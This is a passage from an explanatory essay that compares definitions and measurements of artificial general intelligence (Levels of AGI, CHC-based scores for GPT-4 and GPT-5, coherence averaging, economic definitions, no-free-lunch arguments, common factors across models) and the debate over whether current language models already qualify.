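| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
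| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. To reach a level of AGI, a system must meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI most closely matched most earlier uses of "AGI".

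This approach replaces "Is it AGI?" with two more precise questions, but Morris and colleagues did not finish answering the second. They left open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Suppose a system performs at Expert level on 60 of 100 tasks and worse than an unskilled person on the other 40. It is Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but it doesn't reach even the lowest level of AGI if "most" means 90%.

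The table's two columns also don't show differences in breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general, and they proposed five levels of generality instead. Such a scale would distinguish a model that can handle all office work from one that can only write and program.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper on which tasks to test, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Evaluators would give a system private tests of each faculty, then give the same tests under the same conditions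 to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

A system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. One above the median on all ten would match the cognitive abilities of at least half the sample. But the paper's only profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

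They also recommended testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may be impossible to separate. This makes the result more relevant to what users will experience. By this standard, a model can become more intelligent when an engineer improves its harness, which they compared to saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

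### A profile of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tested real systems and defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different tests vary together. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

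Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so a total of 100 would mean AGI. They adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and many of these tests are easy for a well-educated adult. One memory task is to recall the gist of a story. The scores below are for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
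| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, but both models scored zero in storing memories. Developers have since released much stronger models, but in August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also used the 2025 scores. A newer product might score much higher on memory if its harness saved notes between conversations and the testers counted those notes as part of the system, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

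The total depends heavily on the choice of abilities. According to the same November paper, Hendrycks and colleagues started from a list of sixteen broad abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and bodily movement. If those six had counted equally and GPT-5 had scored zero on all of them, its total would have been about 36%. Leaving them out is reasonable in a definition of cognitive ability, but giving the rest equal weight is harder to defend, because a system then gains as much from perfect speed as from perfect reasoning.

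A deeper objection is that the CHC groups come from correlations among people's scores, and models' abilities may not fall into the same groups. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that on a set of four benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models were included. If the pattern changes this much when developers adopt a new training method, a test that isolates an ability in people may measure something else in a model. The paper therefore distinguishes between using a score to describe the test results, to measure an underlying ability and to predict performance elsewhere, each of which needs its own evidence.

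Hendrycks and colleagues said their score does not directly predict automation, because it leaves out the specialised knowledge that many jobs require. But it does show where a model is weak, which a single benchmark in mathematics or programming cannot do.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

The total in the table is the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average), so a high score in one ability can make up for a zero in another. A system that scores 50% on all ten abilities and one that scores 100% on five and 0% on the rest both average 50%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 50% for the first system but 0% for the second, because a single zero makes the product zero.

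Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argued that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, since a weakness in one, such as memory, can hold back the others. He used a family of averages that includes both of these. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and a number *p* other than zero, the average is:

AGIₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Lower values of *p* penalise weak areas more. For the uneven system, *p* = 0.5 gives 25%, because the square roots of the scores average 5 and the square of 5 is 25. The even system gets 50% for any *p*.

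To avoid picking one value of *p*, Fourati averaged AGIₚ over all values from −1 to 1. On this coherence measure, the even system still scores 50%, while the uneven one scores about 12%. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. GPT-5, whose arithmetic mean Fourati gives as 58% instead of 57%, falls to 24%.

Fourati supported the 24% figure by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles. This is weak evidence because the measure and ARC-AGI-2 assess different things, so their percentages need not agree. The measure also has a problem with zeros. Fourati replaced them with a tiny positive number to avoid dividing by zero, and GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on the number chosen. A number a thousand times smaller would cut the mean to about 8%, and a true zero would make it 0%.

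Henry Molaison, an American patient, lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. A measure that gave him a score near zero would be a poor measure of his intelligence, but it would better reflect his inability to live independently or hold most jobs. The severe penalty in Fourati's measure similarly makes it more convincing as a test of whether a system could stand in for a person across the full range of tasks than as a test of how intelligent the system is. The ordinary average overstates GPT-5's ability to stand in for a person in this way.

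### Economically valuable work

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition distinguishes general from narrow systems by how much paid work they can do better than humans. OpenAI made autonomy part of the definition, whereas Morris and colleagues treat it as a separate choice about how to use a system.

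The Charter's standard is closer to what governments and workers want to know than any score on a psychological test. But as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, it leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. A system that outperformed people in law, finance and software would cover a larger share of wages than of hours, because those jobs pay well. Whether a system meets the standard also depends on whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues inferred from the closure of OpenAI's robotics division in 2021 that the company did not intend to include it.

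Economic value is also an imperfect guide to intelligence. Some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price even if they help people succeed at paid work. A system might be able to do a job but never do it, because the law forbids it or customers prefer a person. Morris and colleagues therefore thought a definition should refer to what a system could do, not what companies have used it for. Automation can also change what work is worth. If it makes a kind of work very cheap, that work will make up a smaller share of the economy's value, and the remaining human work a larger one. A system could therefore keep improving without getting closer to meeting a definition based on economic value.

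Other economic definitions are more specific but narrower. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. This is easy to check, but a system that was good only at trading might pass. Fortune (2024) reported in July that OpenAI had drawn up a five-tier scale to track its own progress, including a tier for AI that could do the "work of an organization". Such a scale avoids a single threshold, but someone must still judge when a system has reached each tier.

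The definition of AGI had financial consequences in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which first invested in the company in 2019. Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI could therefore gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft had reason to resist. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profits. This definition measures commercial success, so a narrow system could meet it if it were profitable enough.

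In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models developed after AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. They revised the contract again in April 2026, and the revenue payments now run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, so a declaration of AGI would no longer end them.

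The panel dealt with a problem that Aguilera Briones raises about definitions in general. A company that profits from a particular verdict may have a sensible definition, but it should not be the only judge of whether a system meets it. Independent judges would still have needed a precise definition, and the Charter's wording would have left them to decide what "most" meant.

### GPT-5 under all five definitions

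GPT-5 is a useful test case because it has a published psychometric score. It is not AGI under the psychometric definition, which requires 100%, because it scored 57% on the ordinary average and 24% on the coherence measure.

Legg and Hutter's definition does not determine whether GPT-5 is generally intelligent, because nobody can compute GPT-5's score and the definition sets no threshold. GPT-5 would arguably score higher than Deep Blue, since it can cope with far more kinds of environment, but even this assumes a reasonable choice of reference machine, which determines how much each environment counts toward the score.

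GPT-5 does poorly under Chollet's definition. It has a wide range of skills, but it needed an enormous amount of text to acquire them, and it scored badly on puzzles designed to make that text less useful. Nobody has calculated how efficiently it acquires skills, so this judgment is based on one kind of test.

GPT-5 is at least Emerging on the Levels of AGI scale, like the weaker models of 2023. Whether it is Competent depends on a list of tasks that has not been specified. Its scores in reading, writing and mathematics suggest that it would pass many such tasks, but its inability to store new memories is a serious obstacle because Morris and colleagues treat learning new skills as essential to generality.

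GPT-5 almost certainly does not meet the Charter's definition either. Even Claude Fable 5.2, a much later and stronger model, scored below 50% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. That benchmark covers a small part of the economy, but a system that outperformed people at most valuable work should do far better on it.

Aguilera Briones examined a broader claim, that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported this claim. The psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions did not, nor did those that sort systems into levels. Under the economic definitions, the claim could not be settled without evidence of how much human labour the systems could replace.

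A newer model may improve by one definition and not by another. If training on many more examples of office work lets a model do more of that work well, the model moves closer to the Charter's threshold. But its intelligence in Chollet's sense may not have risen, because the extra skill came from extra experience.

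## The case that no intelligence is general

Most definitions of AGI take people as the example of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people are specialists too, so matching them would not make a machine general. They want researchers to stop aiming for generality and instead build systems that quickly learn to do useful things better than people. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who won the Turing Award.

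### People as specialists

Natural selection shaped human abilities for survival, so people find it easy to walk across a crowded room and hard to play chess. The reverse is true of computers, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox. Some animals are also very good at things people do badly, such as finding their way by echoes. Goldfeder and colleagues think humans seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

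One defence of human generality is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move around, think abstractly and do many other things. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. That answer confuses breadth with depth, because someone who cooks, keeps accounts and plays chess, all at an average level, has a wide range of abilities even if experts would do better at each.

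Another defence is that people can train for almost any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better answer to this one. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest chess player ever, yet it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. Carlsen seems good only because we compare him with other humans. This shows that human learning has limits that are easy to overlook, but people can still learn chess and thousands of other things that evolution never prepared them for.

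### Judging systems by how fast they learn

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement for AGI. A system with it could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. It would not need these skills at the start, and they measure progress by how fast a system acquires new ones. They consider their definition closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call such a system general. They also reject his use of humans as the standard, because a program that learns by playing against itself can surpass people without imitating them.

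Goldfeder and colleagues use the word "useful" to exclude endless pointless tasks, but they don't define it. Speed is also an incomplete measure. A model that has already trained on Spanish will probably learn Italian faster than one that hasn't, even if the other model is the better learner. Chollet's formula corrects for this by dividing by prior knowledge and experience.

The proposal is also closer to AGI than it seems. A system that could learn to outdo people at every human task would meet most definitions of AGI once it had learned them. A forum reply to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. The same discussion calls it somewhat reasonable to object only to the term "AGI", and describes that position as close to LeCun's.

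Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to beat broad ones, so the dispute is about more than words. A developer with limited computing power has less of it for each task if the system must cover many. Training on several tasks at once can also make a model worse at some of them, which researchers call negative transfer. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on protein structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it.

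Those who argue that no intelligence is general make an exception for broad systems that contain specialised parts and send each problem to the right one. This is a large concession, since some language models already send different inputs to different subsets of their parameters. For someone who wants help with both a tax return and a Greek poem, such a model is general, however it is organised internally.

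### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. It states that, averaged over every possible problem, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases they haven't seen. *Response to Blake Richards* discusses an earlier use of the theorem against AGI and replies that some systems would definitely count as AGI, even though there is no sharp line between AI and AGI.

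*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose we have tasted six kinds and disliked them all. Each of the other two could be bad or tasty, so there are four possibilities. The table gives the number of mistakes each of three predictions would make.

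| Truth about the two untasted kinds | Prediction: both bad | Prediction: both tasty | Prediction: first bad, second tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| First bad, second tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First tasty, second bad | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Predicting that the untasted kinds will be like the others is, on average, no better than predicting the opposite. The same is true of larger problems. If there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible labels, and we know the labels of *m* inputs, then *k*^(*n*−*m*) labellings fit what we know. An unseen input has each possible label in exactly 1/*k* of these labellings. In the oatmeal example, *n* is 8, *k* is 2 and *m* is 6, so 2², or 4, labellings fit, and each untasted kind is tasty in half of them.

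The averages come out equal because the calculation gives every labelling the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible. If all labellings are equally likely, the taste of each kind is like a separate coin toss, and six bad bowls are no evidence about the seventh. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years but, on the theorem's assumption, is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

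The real world is much more regular than that. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured its regularity by compression. Almost no random data can be compressed. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels to well below their original size in most of the real datasets they tested.

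They also found that one kind of learner can learn from very different kinds of data. They took tables of figures on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned the correct labels more readily than random labels, although the tables had no spatial structure. Language models favoured simple sequences even before training, when their weights were random. These results undermine the claim that every field needs its own learning algorithm. They are weaker evidence about whether one trained model can do everything, because the researchers trained the vision networks separately on each dataset.

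The theorem still proves that a learner must favour some patterns over others before it sees any data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that experience alone can't supply this first preference. They imagine creatures that each have a fixed rule for turning any whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives only if its rule returns the same number. After three days with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those three right. But if every possible rule was equally common in the original population, only one survivor in 19 will get a new number right on the fourth day. Evolution could produce good learners only if simple rules were more common from the start, and Ebtekar and colleagues think that in nature they were.

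*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that any claim of general learning presupposes a structured set of tasks. This is correct, but it rules out only a learner that does well in every imaginable world. Someone who calls a system general can mean that it can learn many kinds of tasks in the actual world.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe an ideal learner of this kind, based on the work of Ray Solomonoff. It considers every possible program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. A program's length depends on the programming language, as it did in Legg and Hutter's formula, so Ebtekar and colleagues let the programs use all the information the learner already has. They prove that a rival can predict better only to the extent that its code contains further information about the data. A specialist's advantage over this learner therefore comes from knowing part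 of the answer in advance. But no computer can run the ideal learner, and when computing power is limited, a specialist can also predict better by using that power more efficiently.

### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had already argued in public with Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, about whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports their exchange of December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence, and that human generality was "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, in which people lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. He also called predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional, partly because he doubts that language models can lead to it.

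Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns, but argued that brains and AI foundation models are approximately Turing machines, so with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. Elon Musk sided with him.

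Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right that Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines proves little, because universality in Turing's sense can't distinguish a general intelligence from a narrow one. With enough memory, an ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable, but it won't learn French unless someone gives it a program that can learn.

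Every system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, because almost all of them are as patternless as a list of coin tosses and nothing can learn them. That fraction is therefore a poor measure of generality. By that measure, a person and a chess program are about equally narrow, even though the person can learn to cook, drive and speak Portuguese.

Hassabis made a better point about chess when he said how amazing it was that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. People also built the programs that beat Carlsen. These examples support the modest claim that human learning extends far beyond the tasks that shaped it, and most definitions of AGI need no more than that. Goldfeder and colleagues accept much of this when they praise people's ability to adapt, but they think this ability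 stays within the range of tasks that people evolved to handle. Quantum mechanics and aircraft design are hard to fit into that range unless it is so wide that calling it "specialised" is misleading.

### The common factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. According to Krakauer, researchers have since found the same pattern in many populations. The general factors from separate sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. The factor also helps predict education, job performance and health.

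The correlations don't prove that a single ability underlies them. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that they could arise if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. Abilities may also help one another develop. A child who reads well, for example, learns more words, which makes other lessons easier.

The factor can't show whether people are specialists either, because it comes from differences between people on tests that people can do. If everyone fails a task, their scores don't differ, and the task has no effect on *g*.

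### The common factor in models

Krakauer looked for the general factor in language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis used the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. These five tested general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

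Krakauer rescaled the scores so that each benchmark contributed one unit of variation, then found the weighted sum of scores that captured the most variation. This first factor accounted for 4.5 of the 5 units, or 90%. With five benchmarks, the first factor would account for at least 20% even if the benchmarks were unrelated. This minimum changes with the number of benchmarks, so percentages from different sets of tests are only roughly comparable.

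To correct for the general improvement in newer models, Krakauer used each model's release date to predict its score on each benchmark, then analysed how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. Krakauer also compared models released within a few months of each other.

| Models compared on the five benchmarks | Number of models | Share of variation captured by the first factor |
|---|---|---|
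| All, with original scores | 19 | 90% |
| All, after correcting for release date | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

Other researchers have found strong common factors in larger samples. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one that explained 66% of the variance across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. There is therefore good evidence for a common factor.

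Its decline over time is much less certain. Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to developers specialising, for example in programming or long chains of reasoning, after a period when they had all been training larger models on more data. But each period included only seven models. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and scores vary less as they approach the maximum, which can weaken correlations even if the models have not become more specialised. The even lower figure of 64%, for models released after September 2024, is based on only four models. Krakauer also tested for a second factor by comparing the results with 10,000 random shuffles of the scores, but could not confirm one in any group large enough to test.

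Krakauer also suggests that models trade one skill for another. After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24. However, the subtraction alone would produce about this figure, even without any trade-off. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of −0.25.

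### What a common factor would prove

A common factor describes a group of systems, so it can't show that any one of them is general. If we tested a hundred chess programs on openings, tactics and endgames, the stronger programs would probably do better on all three. This would produce a large common factor, but every program would still be narrow. Conversely, a group of systems that all got full marks on every test would have no common factor, because their scores would not differ.

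The choice of tests matters for the same reason. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence because that would require evidence from both verbal and spatial tests, and their benchmarks were too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* likewise warns that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. A factor also doesn't reveal its cause. Models may do well on all the tests because they have one broad ability, or because their developers used more data and computing power, which improved many separate abilities.

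The factor is evidence against the idea that a model must get worse at programming to get better at science, since models that are good at one are usually good at the other. But it doesn't test the claim that a specialist would beat a generalist on the same budget. People with expensive houses also tend to have expensive cars, because some people are richer than others, even though anyone who spends more on a house has less left for a car. A fair test would give two developers the same computing power, have one train a model for a single field and the other for many, and compare the models in that field.

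## Whether today's models are already generally intelligent

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, 2026), Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued that current language models are already generally intelligent by the standard we apply to people. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They considered it coherent to say that even people lack general intelligence, but thought this view too far removed from most discussion of AI. Most of their critics also compare models with people, but doubt that good answers are enough to show general intelligence or think that models still lack abilities it requires.

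### The argument from behaviour

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already argued in 2023, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the chatbots of that year were general in the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the languages they used and the kinds of data they could process. They compared the chatbots with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later ones far outdo it. Above all, they thought, the chatbots could take on a new task from a description, even one that no engineer had planned for. A user could explain that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take", and ask for more.

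Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that these models made simple arithmetic mistakes. They also said that passing a law exam did not qualify a model to be a lawyer, because developers often tuned models' training to the exam's questions. Their claim is therefore compatible with Morris and colleagues' rating of the same models as Emerging AGI, a level that requires only the performance of an unskilled person.

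Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas considers language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader range of abilities. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, who can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not cleanly separate in a model.

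Chen and three colleagues asked for depth as well as breadth. They began with a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They thought any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't. According to Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, they did not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like way of thinking or superhuman ability. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and they wanted to judge machines the same way. They argued that if a system performs well enough in enough fields, general intelligence is the best explanation.

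They sorted the evidence into three tiers, each more demanding than the last.

| Tier | Evidence required | Did the best models meet it in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | No |

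They did not think general intelligence required the third tier, because very few people reach it. AI has since come closer to that tier. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an internal model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

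That month OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. It also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements, because the stronger model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof and Astra only formalised and checked it.

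Chen and colleagues replied to many objections. One is that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding and so must fail on truly new problems. Models' success at olympiads, which set new problems every year, counts against that prediction.

A reader quoted in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) made a narrower claim, that models can interpolate between their training examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. Another reader answered that this is very hard to test, because when data have many dimensions, almost every new case lies outside the range of the old ones. By that standard, nearly everything a model does is extrapolation. For example, if we take a thousand unrelated measurements of each of a thousand people, the next person we measure has about an 86% chance of setting a new record,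 high or low, on at least one.

Another objection is that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues answered that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Marcus uses a stricter definition in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, which requires a stable internal representation that the system updates as events unfold. He argues that language models fail at this even in chess, whose rules are stable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, still forfeited up to 8.5% of its games on one chess benchmark by making an illegal move. But Othello-GPT tracked the board well enough to make almost no illegal moves, so a network trained to predict sequences can form the kind of model Marcus describes. His evidence shows that general-purpose models do this unreliably, but not that they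 are incapable of it.

### Whether it matters how a system produces its answers

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the argument from behaviour in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* He noted that a look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent, and argued that anyone who infers intelligence from behaviour must take into account everything else they know. In a grocery store, a glance is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but not if we know that many people have spent a long time making objects that only look like fruit. Similarly, we know that engineers built language models to produce human-like answers, so those answers are weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answers from a person. An alien's answers would be better evidence than a model's, because the alien presumably evolved as we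 did.

Maudlin is right that a system's origin is relevant evidence, but how much it matters depends on what else could explain the system's answers. For a language model, the main alternatives to intelligence are memorisation and superficial tricks. Researchers can test for memorisation with new problems, and they can trace a model's internal activity to examine how it produces its answers. When another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough to count as proof of intelligence by itself, Maudlin said no. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

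Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, went further and argued that we already have a sufficient explanation of what language models do, because we know that developers optimised them to predict tokens. We have no such explanation for people, he argued, so we attribute their behaviour to intelligence. By this reasoning, if neuroscientists one day explained everything people say in terms of neurons, people would apparently stop being intelligent. But an explanation at one level doesn't rule out another. Knowing that a model learned by predicting tokens also tells us little about how it solves a geometry problem, just as knowing that people evolved by natural selection tells us little about how they solve one.

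Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, even when they had never seen the photographs before. This did not show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else.

Their main evidence about language models comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), which compared three models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard and MBFC, two organisations that assess outlets' reliability. The models often agreed with the human evaluators but used different criteria. When the evidence about an outlet was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, and mentioned the lack of corroboration or the consequences of a mistake. The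 models tended to give a confident rating even when told the evidence was uncertain.

This shows that agreement on a verdict can hide a difference in judgment, and overconfidence is a fault. But the models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.1 405B, all released in 2024, and the first two were their makers' cheaper versions. A different process also isn't always worse. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people and three newer models to rate the logic of the same comments on news headlines. Labels saying whether a human or an AI had written the comment influenced the people more than the models.

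Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accused their opponents of weakening the definition of AGI. Earlier definitions only partly support them. They cite Legg and Hutter, whose formula counts the rewards an agent earns, regardless of how it earns them. Gubrud's 1997 definition was also about behaviour. They have a stronger case when they say that AGI has always required success in unfamiliar situations, and that scores on benchmarks that developers can train for are poor evidence of this. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) likewise argues that existing benchmarks don't cover everything general intelligence needs, so rising scores can't show that a model has it.

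Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism. But only a behaviourist would hold that behaviour alone settles whether a model is generally intelligent. The *Nature* argument depends only on the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, which is how the paper describes our judgements of other people.

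### "Intelligence" and "general intelligence"

Some readers of Daily Nous thought the Nature article changed the subject when it discussed bodies and goals. To show that intelligence doesn't require a body, the article argued that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated only by radio. It also mentioned the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. To show that intelligence doesn't require independent goals, it gave the example of the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked.

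Two commenters, Will Conner and Daniel Story, replied that these examples concern intelligence, whereas the article was meant to be about general intelligence, which it had defined as the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks. An alien that could only talk might be brilliant without being generally intelligent, especially if controlling one's movements counts as a cognitive task, as Story thought. Conner added that Hawking had a body and goals of his own. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds another shift, from "general intelligence" to "AGI". People often use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, so the term makes a modest conclusion sound dramatic.

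The charge is fair, but it weakens the argument about goals more than the argument about bodies. Many definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks, and the authors could have done the same. A body could still matter as a way of learning. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that text omits much of the common sense people learn by acting in the world, but also that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect.

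Setting goals and learning a job are harder to leave out, because nearly every adult does these cognitive tasks. Models that can't do them may not meet the paper's own definition, however good their answers are.

### Surveys of researchers

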